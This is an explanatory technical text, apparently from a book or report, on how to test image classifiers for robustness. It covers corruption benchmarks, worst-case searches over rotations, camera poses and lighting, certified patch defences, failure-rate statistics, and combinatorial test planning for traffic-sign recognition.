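Suppose S contains 500 combinations of shift and rotation, and a classifier mislabels every image under exactly 10 of them. A tester who applies one random combination to each image will measure an accuracy of about 98%. An adversary who can try all 500 will find a failure for every image, so the worst-case accuracy is 0%. If a second classifier mislabels the same 2% of images under every combination and always labels the rest correctly, its average-case and worst-case accuracy are both 98%.

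Repeated random tries lie between the two measures. For the first classifier, the chance that k random combinations include a failure is:

1 − 0.98ᵏ

If each try has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 18% in 10 tries and 87% in 100. A camera that films a stop sign for three seconds at 30 frames per second records 90 frames. With independent errors at the same rate, the classifier would mislabel at least one frame in 84% of approaches, but only about two frames per approach on average. Combining predictions across frames could correct those two errors, but not the errors from a sticker that causes the same mistake in all 90.

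### Web-scale training data and ImageNet-C

Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C measure a classifier's average performance across corruptions. Most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are unfamiliar to a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this no longer holds for models trained on web images, which include grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. LAION is a family of very large collections of captioned web images used to train CLIP-type models. When Li and colleagues searched a LAION collection of 400 million images for the names of the corruptions, they easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. A high score may therefore come from familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to cope with new ones.

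Li and colleagues also compared the image sets using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of a network's features differ between two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. No threshold on this scale separates familiar images from new ones, so the figures show only that LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is. Li and colleagues also cite models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying more of the image.

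ImageNet-C is still of some use for ranking models. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on it and on LAION-C have a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models come in the same order on both. Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C separates models better, because accuracies on it have a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. But their calculation seems to include all five intensity levels, so much of that spread may come from differences between the levels, not between models. The average scores they list for four models pretrained on LAION range only from 36% to 57%.

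### LAION-C and its human comparison

LAION-C uses distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched moves parts of the image sideways and shifts the colour channels against each other.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.
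- Geometric shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs onto it.

Each distortion has five levels. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 images. They set the strongest levels so that either people or a medium-sized ViT would do no better than guessing (6.25%), which makes the averages low by design.

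Nineteen people took part in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels, was:

| | All six | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
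| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H | 57.3 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |

EVA-G is a large vision transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, followed a written prompt to choose among the categories. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

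The ResNet-50 reaches 81% on ordinary ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes, but only 20% on these distorted images with 16 classes. EVA-G beats the best people overall because it scores higher on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, although the best person scores higher on the other three distortions. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the "best person" row combines the best of each group rather than showing one individual.

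The lead on shapes and stickers may not reflect better recognition of hidden objects. The shapes cover between 62% and 93% of the object and the stickers between 66% and 92%, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background remains visible. The figures for these two distortions are also less certain than the others, because a breakdown by level in the same paper averages about 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers for the CLIP ViT-H, not the 64.4% and 24.6% above. Even if the two columns were swapped, EVA-G would still beat the best person on both.

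Li and colleagues also checked whether people and models fail on the same images. Let p_o be the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e the share expected if their errors were independent. Then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A person with 55% accuracy and a model with 67% would agree on about 52% of the images by chance. If they agree on 65%, κ is about 0.28. The measured values of κ were no higher than about 0.45, so similar accuracy does not mean that people and models find the same images difficult.

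To test whether the distorted images still contain enough information, the researchers trained the CLIP ViT-H further on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so most of the information was still there. The gains also indicate roughly how much a score can rise just from familiarity with a distortion, which is why the ImageNet-C scores of web-trained models are in doubt.

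LAION-C uses unrealistic images, such as mosaics of other photographs, so that they will be unfamiliar to classifiers. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) chose realism instead in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator to add 14 changes of weather and style, such as snow, in gradually increasing strength. For each image, they recorded the failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gives a wrong label. When they tested more than 40 classifiers, the ranking depended on the type of change and its strength. One classifier might be better in light snow and another in heavy snow, and a test with a single snow setting would miss this.

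An image generator can also remove the object when it adds snow. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to discard such images. On manually checked images, it removed 88% of the bad ones and 12% of the good ones. An existing filter, which compares the image with a text naming the class, removed 90% of the bad ones and 36% of the good ones. Many of the good images that the existing filter discarded were hard to classify, so it made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. The generator was also trained on web images, so its snow scenes may be as familiar to a web-trained classifier as ImageNet-C's fog.

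### Ordinary accuracy predicts most of the rest

A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its accuracy on changed images minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that most training methods meant to improve robustness left ρ near zero on natural shifts. More training data was the main exception, but its effect was small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 percentage points. EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN that also learned from 300 million images collected by Google, had a ρ of 1.1, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.2.

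To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its source, Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of its images. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both ordinary and changed images, but the networks stayed on the line. Reducing the number of classes had no effect on ρ either. More images of the same kind may therefore raise accuracy without adding robustness, while images from new sources can improve both. The experiment covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet, so it does not rule out an effect at much larger sizes.

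Testers would like a quick digital test that predicts performance on real photographs. Taori and colleagues found no single digital change that did so consistently, though brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most. But models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on the natural test sets, so robustness to these digital changes seems to predict robustness on real photographs without causing it.

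*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison beyond ImageNet to small everyday pictures, satellite images, wildlife photographs and object pose estimation. Accuracy under the shift again closely tracked ordinary accuracy across different architectures, training set sizes and training durations. The relationship was weaker for some digital corruptions and for tissue images from different hospitals. Where the relationship holds, a developer can improve robustness by improving ordinary accuracy, but this needs checking in cases such as corruptions and medical images.

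CLIP-type models may have a high ρ on sketches and paintings because their training data contains similar pictures. Li and colleagues cite later work that found overlap between such test sets and LAION's 400 million images. Comparing these models with others trained on similar web images would be fairer than comparing them with the line for ImageNet-trained networks.

### Searching through rotations and shifts

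The example with 500 shifts and rotations has a real counterpart. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tested a ResNet-50 on single random combinations, on the worst of ten random combinations, and on the worst of a grid with 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations. Accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was:

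| Training | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| Without random crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| On the worst of 10 at each step | 76.1 | 73.2 | not reported | 52.8 |

One random change lowers the standard network's accuracy by 13 points, and the full search lowers it by 45. The errors are concentrated in some of the images. If every image failed under 37% of the combinations, only about 1% of images would be classified correctly in all ten random tries (0.634¹⁰ ≈ 0.01), but 47.8% were. Real classifiers therefore lie between the two invented ones. They classify some photographs correctly under every combination on the grid and misclassify others under many.

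Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with images on a larger black canvas, so that no part of the picture left the frame, and trained the network on such images too. Worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%, so lost image content does not explain the drop.

Attacks on a network usually follow the gradient, changing the input step by step in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. This works well for changes to individual pixels. For rotations and shifts, it left the standard network with an accuracy of 63.1%, twice its accuracy under the grid search. The error has many small peaks as the angle and position change, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on a low one. Ten random guesses at the angle and position lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. A developer who used only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated the network's worst-case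 accuracy.

The same caution applies to the remedies. Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under a random change by 5 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 10. The better method was to try ten combinations of rotation and shift for each training image and train on the one with the highest error. This took about six times as long and raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Adding a vote over the network's labels for several randomly moved copies of each test image brought worst-case accuracy to 56%. These figures are for a ResNet-50 from 2017, and a current vision encoder would need its own grid search.

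### Moving the camera and the lamps

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched through camera positions and lighting in 3D scenes, where moving the camera can show sides of an object that rotating a flat image cannot. They rendered 40 objects from each of 11 categories, with about 1,000 combinations of camera and light per object. Every object had the same kind of plain material and a constant background, so a classifier could not use texture or scenery to identify the category.

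The training and test settings came from the same known ranges, and the search stayed within them. So a common explanation for adversarial failures, that the attacked image is unlike anything in the training data, does not apply here.

The search starts from an image that the network labels correctly. It tries a group of slightly different camera or light settings, keeps those that bring the network closest to an error, and draws the next group near them. It needs only the network's outputs and no gradient. The table shows ordinary accuracy on the objects used in training and the share of correctly labelled images for which the search found an error:

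| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| CNN with blur before subsampling | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant CNN | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |

The first ResNet-18 would classify about 0.75 × (1 − 0.71) = 22% of images correctly both before and after the camera search. Successful camera searches moved the camera by 1.8% of its range on average. Lighting searches succeeded less often and needed a larger change, 6.5% of the range. Blurring before subsampling, which Zhang proposed to counter one-pixel shifts, also seems to help when the camera moves, but does not solve the problem. The transformers did worst, but they also had the lowest ordinary accuracy, and half a million images is a small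 training set for them. The table is therefore poor evidence about transformers trained on web-scale data.

Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera angles or lighting conditions where errors occurred, so a manufacturer could not make these networks safe by excluding a few difficult angles.

To find out why such errors exist, Madan and colleagues trained small networks to separate two sets of random points. Each point was a list of 20, 100 or 500 numbers. The networks reached more than 99% accuracy on new points, yet a search almost always found a misclassified point near a correctly classified one, still within the range of the training data. Only very large training sets prevented this. Points with 100 numbers required almost a hundred times as much training data as points with 20, and for points with 500 numbers even 10 million training points were not enough. The researchers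 explain that, in spaces with many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of their class's region, but random samples rarely cover the places just beside that edge. A network can therefore misplace its boundary slightly and lose almost no average accuracy. They could not draw the corresponding boundary for images, so this explanation remains plausible but unproven for the rendered objects.

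In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested views far outside the usual range by placing 30 detailed 3D objects, mostly vehicles, at random positions, distances and rotations. Inception-v3, a CNN from 2015, labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, but for the median object it was right in only 3% of the random poses. The 3% figure reflects average performance over a very wide set of poses, not the worst case. The set includes upside-down buses and distant, very small ones, some of which people might also fail to name.

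In the same study, switching from bright to dark light changed accuracy by about 2 points for the median object. This is weak evidence of robustness to lighting, because accuracy was already near 3% and had little room to fall. Alcorn and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3. If ResNet-50 also mislabels about 97% of all poses, most of that overlap would occur without any special similarity between the networks.

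### Patterns that keep working when the view changes

A physical attacker has less control than a program that edits pixels. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign chooses the pattern once, and then traffic and weather determine the distance, angle and light. The measure of success combines a worst case and an average:

attack strength = the highest value, over all allowed patterns, of the average success over viewing conditions

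*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a test on 1,000 altered images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. The researchers applied 1,000 random transformations to each image, and the classifier returned the target label in 96.4% of cases on average. They also altered the surface textures of 3D objects and tested 200 of these textures in 100 random views each, with varying distance, lighting and rotation.

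The experiments did not use road signs, and the 96.4% comes from digital transformations, so it does not measure how often a sticker would work on a road. The result does show that adversarial changes can survive a new viewing angle. For a patch on a sign, a useful report would give the success rate for each distance and lighting condition, along with the result for a harmless patch of the same size, because ordinary occlusion might cause some of the errors.

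### Turning consistency under masks into a guarantee

A failed attack does not prove that a defence works, since a better search might find one that succeeds. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that can guarantee the correct label on some images for any patch up to a stated size, whatever its appearance or position. The method works with any classifier and uses a set of masks that are large enough, and overlap enough, that every patch of the allowed size fits entirely within at least one of them.

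1. The program covers the image with each mask in turn and records the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, the program takes each mask whose label differs from the majority. It leaves that mask in place and adds every mask in the set, one at a time. If the label never changes, the program returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

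Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch. One mask, m, hides the patch completely, so the attacked image with m in place is identical to the clean image with the same mask. The classifier therefore labels it correctly.

If all the first-round labels agree, they match the label for m, which is correct. If they disagree, a wrong minority label fails the second step, because adding m hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes when m is the first mask, because the patch stays hidden whatever the second mask covers, and the program returns it. If the correct label is in the majority, every minority label is wrong and fails, so the program returns the majority label.

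To certify an image, the tester only has to check all pairs of masks on the clean version. With 36 masks, that means 36 single masks and 630 pairs. This kind of occlusion test differs from the earlier ones because it covers every position in a fixed set, while a test with random black squares samples only some of them.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the method labels 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and certifies 62.1% against a square patch that covers 2% of the pixels, or about 32 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. The remaining 21.8% are labelled correctly when clean but have no guarantee against such a patch, although a patch that changes the label may not exist for every one of them.

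The guarantee holds only up to the stated size. It does not cover a branch across half of a sign, a change of light or a shadow larger than the mask. It also requires the object to remain recognisable behind two masks, so the defence suits large objects better than small ones. A distant stop sign 30 pixels wide can disappear completely behind one mask, leaving only the background as a possible clue to the correct label.

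### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Developers often train networks on adversarial changes to individual pixels, each too small for people to notice. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this makes networks more robust in general, including to rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the training raised worst-case accuracy under rotation and shift from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 80.2%. On handwritten digits, the same training lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. When the researchers combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the drops in accuracy roughly added up.

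Corruptions show a more regular pattern. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, split images into frequencies. Low frequencies are slow changes across the image, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail. Let C(x) be the corrupted version of image x, and let H keep only the high frequencies. The share of a corruption's energy in fine detail is:

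‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

The share is high for noise and low for fog and reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues expected that training on noise would make a network rely less on fine detail, and so help with the first kind of corruption and harm the second. Their accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, in percent, bear this out:

| Test images | Standard training | Trained with Gaussian noise | Trained with AutoAugment |
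|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 34.0 |

Training on noise raised accuracy by 25 points on noisy images and lowered it by about 10 on foggy ones. Adversarial training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 68% to 83% under shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light, and fell from 90% to 73% in fog. Developers therefore can't count on adversarial training to help a classifier cope with poor light. Even the heavy augmentation that raised scores on ImageNet-C did not help with real camera exposures.

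Frequency does not fully explain robustness, as Yin and colleagues found when they tried to use it to improve performance in fog. They trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency but not its structure, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They also suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail quite easily, but not low frequencies, because these carry most of a photograph's content.

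More varied training images worked better. AutoAugment, for example, applies a learned mixture of image operations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because these also appear in the test. The reduced version still improved accuracy on most corruptions, including contrast, but not on zoom blur.

The benefits of adversarial training sometimes carry over to natural images. Taori and colleagues found one adversarially trained network with a ρ of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as paintings and sculptures. It was also 5.7 points more accurate on this set than the same network without adversarial training, so the high ρ did not come only from a loss of ordinary accuracy. Renditions often lack the usual surface detail, which may be why a network trained to ignore small pixel changes did well on them.

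A larger training set might help with many changes at once. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The six groups of test images included ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, pasted objects and coloured geometric masks. For each model, they measured the share of correctly labelled images that it mislabelled after the change, and fitted a line:

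failure rate in percent = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion training images lowers the failure rate from about 36% to 23%. Just a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a similar fall, 13.4 points. The two effects overlap because larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59). The largest DINOv2 had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, although some competitors were trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the careful selection of its training images, but the models also differ in size and training method.

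In a smaller experiment, training ResNet-50s on photographs covered with geometric masks improved their accuracy on masks of a different structure, but not on masks in new colours. Six people who labelled such images, choosing from ten classes, stayed above 93% accuracy even with the strongest masks.

Most of these changes seem to be fixed alterations, chosen without searching for the worst version of each image, so in the terms used here they measure an average case, although Zimmerli and colleagues call them all attacks. In the test with rotations and shifts, ResNet-50's accuracy was 63% under a random change and 31% after a full search. The data-scaling formula does not predict how large this difference would be for a model trained on billions of images.

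## Choosing tests for safety-relevant uses

Developers cannot run every test described so far, and many would have little relevance to the intended use. They can narrow the choice by using the operational design domain, which states the conditions under which the system has to work. For example, the domain for a camera system that reads traffic signs might be town roads at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather.

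### From operating conditions to test settings

The car's speed determines how small a sign the classifier must recognise. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 m during one second of reaction time and another 32 m while braking gently at 3 m/s², so it needs to recognise a stop sign from 46 m. With the camera from the pinhole example, the sign is then 16 pixels wide. At 10 m it is 75 pixels wide, which gives a test range of 16 to 75 pixels. At 80 km/h, the car would need about 104 m, and the sign would be only 7 pixels wide. Extending the domain to faster roads would therefore require a better camera as well as more tests.

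The lighting might range from direct sun to headlights alone. For occlusion, the company could survey the town's signs and find that leaves rarely cover more than 40% of a sign. It then has to decide what the car should do about signs outside these ranges.

The next choice is how to space the test levels. A constant ratio works well for size, since going from 16 to 24 pixels adds more useful detail than going from 67 to 75. Five sizes spaced this way would be 16, 24, 35, 51 and 75 pixels. A constant ratio also works well for lighting, with each level perhaps a tenth as bright as the one before. Occlusion could instead rise from 0 to 40% in equal steps of 10 percentage points.

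Even steps in a setting can still have uneven effects on accuracy. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, tested networks on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images with five levels of each difficulty. The accuracy of a network with ordinary training and augmentation, in percent, was:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5 | 74.8 | 60.9 |
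| Haze | 55.2 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Loss of colour | 87.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| Rain | 72.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 |

Between levels 3 and 4, accuracy falls by 12 points in snow but by only 1 in haze. A tester who needs to know where accuracy drops below 80% would add levels between 3 and 4 for snow. For haze, the tester would add levels below 3, because accuracy is already down to 55% at level 3. The tester can find out where to add levels by running a small set of images before the full test.

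### A failure limit for each kind of harm

Missing a stop sign is far more serious than confusing two parking signs, so the company can set a separate limit for each kind of error. In this invented example, the last column gives the number of independent trials without a failure that would support the limit with 95% confidence:

| Error | Possible harm | Failure limit | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
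| Misses a stop sign | Collision at a junction | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Reads a speed limit as higher than it is | Speeding | 0.5% | 598 |
| Reads a speed limit as lower than it is | Sudden braking in traffic | 1% | 299 |
| Confuses two parking signs | A fine | 5% | 59 |

To judge whether 0.1% is strict enough, the company has to estimate how often the situation occurs. If 100,000 cars each pass 1,000 stop signs a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100,000 missed signs a year. If drivers correct all but one in 1,000 of these errors, cars will drive through a stop sign 100 times a year. The company cannot decide from statistics alone whether that is acceptable, and it needs separate evidence for the assumption about drivers.

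Rare conditions could have looser limits because they contribute little to the overall failure rate. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a dark, distant and overgrown sign, a 5% failure rate under those conditions adds only 0.0005 percentage points. However, someone who drives past such a sign every night would face that 5% failure rate regularly.

### What a run without failures proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

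(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, and getting back to 0.1% would take about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure. The tester has to set the rule for extending the test in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

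The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the sample. Three factors at five levels each make 125 combinations. If the tester spreads 3,000 trials evenly over them, each combination gets 24, and 24 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for that combination is below about 12%. Supporting the 0.1% limit for every combination takes 125 × 3,000 = 375,000 trials.

Requiring zero failures in all 125 cells would also reject very good classifiers. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, would fail about 37 times in 375,000 trials and have practically no chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a classifier would need a failure rate of about one in 7 million. A fairer rule would allow up to four failures in 9,200 trials per cell, which also supports the 0.1% limit. The classifier with a 0.01% failure rate would pass this test in all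 125 cells about 72% of the time, but the test requires 1.15 million trials in total.

All these figures assume independent trials, which successive video frames are not. A common correction for m frames per approach, whose errors have a correlation of r, is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

With 90 frames per approach and r = 0.5, 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 66 independent trials. A run without failures then gives an upper bound of about 4.4% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give.

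Software can turn 3,000 photographs of signs into 375,000 test images by applying each of the 125 settings to every photograph. This gives 3,000 trials per setting, but every setting is tested on the same 3,000 signs. If the collection lacks an old sign design that the classifier cannot read, the tests will not reveal that error at any setting.

### Why single-factor tests miss interactions

The plan that needs the fewest tests changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their easiest level. With three factors at five levels each, it covers 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 of the 125 combinations. It does not test the other 112, in which two or three factors change together.

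Sensor noise shows how a classifier can pass all 13 and still fail elsewhere. Suppose that it recognises a letter on a sign by averaging the brightness over one stroke of the letter, and that it needs the noise in this average to be below 2%. Averaging over n pixels divides the noise by √n. If each pixel has 1% noise in daylight and 10% at night, the noise in the average is:

| | Daylight | Night |
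|---|---|---|
| Near sign, 100 pixels per stroke | 0.1% | 1% |
| Distant sign, 4 pixels per stroke | 0.5% | 5% |

The classifier can read a distant sign in daylight and a near sign at night, but not a distant sign at night.

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, covers every pair of levels of any two factors without testing every combination of all three. The tester numbers the five levels of each factor from 0 to 4, then runs every combination of size and light. For each one, the tester sets the occlusion level to the remainder when the sum of the size and light numbers is divided by 5. The resulting 25 combinations include each pair exactly once.

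In ordinary software, one test per combination often suffices, because a faulty combination fails every time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that this may not be enough for learned models, whose outputs vary statistically. Each of the 25 cells still needs thousands of trials to support a low limit on its failure rate.

Metzen (2023) used combinatorial testing to look for weak spots in classifiers of vehicle images. The descriptions of the vehicle varied in viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which made 18,720 possible subgroups. The search covered 1,230 of them, with 16 generated images each. Sixteen images are enough to find a subgroup in which a classifier fails half the time, but not to confirm that a subgroup is safe, since 16 images without an error are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

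### Predicting the combinations that nobody tested

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, describes a method meant to predict the remaining cells. It uses six levels per factor, including "unchanged", so three factors make 216 combinations: one with nothing changed, 15 with one factor changed, 75 with two and 125 with all three.

1. The user chooses the factors and levels that suit the intended use.
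2. The program runs the tests in which at most two factors change. It stops a test early once the accuracy settles, which it checks after every 100 images.
3. It trains a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, to predict from the levels whether the classifier will be right.
4. The forest estimates the accuracy for the 125 combinations with three changes, and the user can ask for the average over any region, such as "strong blur and at least moderate darkening".

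Arif and colleagues also consider a simpler prediction for factors that act independently. If accuracy is 90% with one change, 80% with a second and 70% with a third, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three. This rule predicts too low an accuracy when the classifier already makes mistakes on unchanged images. One of their models has an accuracy of 82.2% on unchanged images. If three changes had no effect on it, the rule would still predict 0.822³ = 55.5%. Multiplying retained accuracies avoids this error, and the random forest does not depend on the rule.

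Even the corrected product assumes that the errors caused by each change are independent. If one change causes errors on 10% of images and another on 20%, and all the images in the first group are also in the second, accuracy with both changes could stay at 80%. If the groups do not overlap, it would be at most 70%. Accuracy could also be far lower, as with the distant sign at night. Only a test that applies both changes together can distinguish these cases.

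Arif and colleagues compared the predictions with full tests on four image tasks and one language task. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The error was mostly smaller for averages over larger regions, but it reached 10.9 points in the region where all three factors were at level 3 or above. Training the forest on tests with few changes worked better than training it on the same number of randomly chosen tests.

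An error of several percentage points is tolerable for finding the regions where a classifier is weak, but far too large for confirming a failure limit of 0.1%. The company could therefore use the predictions to decide which cells to test with thousands of real trials. The method can also miss a failure that appears only when three factors change together, because the forest's training data includes no such combinations. Arif and colleagues recommend adding a few three-factor tests when a developer suspects such a failure.

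Combined changes can also make an image unreadable for people. In street scenes, Arif and colleagues compared two combinations whose severity levels both add up to 10, and judged one probably realistic and the other probably not. They measured realism as a statistical distance from ordinary images, but found that people could identify the object in one image and not in another at the same distance. People therefore have to look at samples from the hardest combinations.

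### Traffic signs in dark and bright images

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains photographs of 43 types of sign. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) used it to test classifiers under a change in brightness from night to day. Robey trained small CNNs on the dark photographs and tested them on the bright ones. With either standard training or training on adversarial pixel changes, the networks labelled only about half of the bright signs correctly.

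The dark photographs are real rather than digitally darkened, but they weren't necessarily taken at night, since a sign in deep shade can look dark at noon. The result also may not hold for a network trained on bright signs and tested on dark ones. That network would have to recognise lettering through noise after seeing it clearly in training, whereas this one had to cope with detail and colours missing from its training images. The CNN tested also had only two convolutional layers, so its results provide little evidence about how a current vision encoder would perform.

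Robey's remedy was to train a second network to turn dark images into bright ones, using unlabelled photographs of both kinds. While the classifier is being trained, the program generates several bright versions of each group of signs and keeps those on which the classifier makes the largest error. Robey reports that this made networks considerably more robust to changes in brightness. But the method needs images from the new conditions, so a developer has to know about them in advance.

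On the CURE-TSR signs, Robey and colleagues trained the generator to go from level 0 to level 2 and tested the classifier at levels 3 to 5. At level 5, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 70.7% in snow and from 47.5% to 70.1% in haze. The training therefore helped in more severe conditions than the generator had learned from, but the classifier still misclassified about three signs in ten.

In the newer test, Arif and colleagues took a CNN with 97.6% accuracy on the German signs and applied darkening, video transmission errors, blur and overexposure to the 12,630 test photographs. Testing all 216 combinations of the first three changes takes 2.7 million classifications. Their method needed about 458,000, which is 83% fewer. But its predictions were less accurate and more variable for the signs, where dark and blurred images matter most, than for everyday pictures, street scenes or text. They attribute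 this to the way the effects of several changes multiply, which becomes harder to predict as the changes get stronger.

The test set has about 294 photographs per sign type on average, so even a perfect score on one type would only show that the failure rate for that type is below about 1%. The study darkened and overexposed the photographs digitally, and it did not vary occlusion. A plan for the town-road system would still need photographs of real signs taken at night, from known distances, with and without leaves in front of them.

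### Night-time braking and reflective clothing

Safety organisations usually test the whole car. In pedestrian braking tests, a dummy crosses the road and the testers record whether the car stops. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, introduced a night-time version in 2022. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the highest rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

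*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, reports that newer cars avoided a simulated pedestrian in 60% of night-time runs, compared with none in similar tests in 2019. The cars approached a robotic adult at 25 mph (40 km/h) on a closed course, according to Carrier Management (2025). Better cameras, headlights, software or brakes could each have contributed to the improvement.

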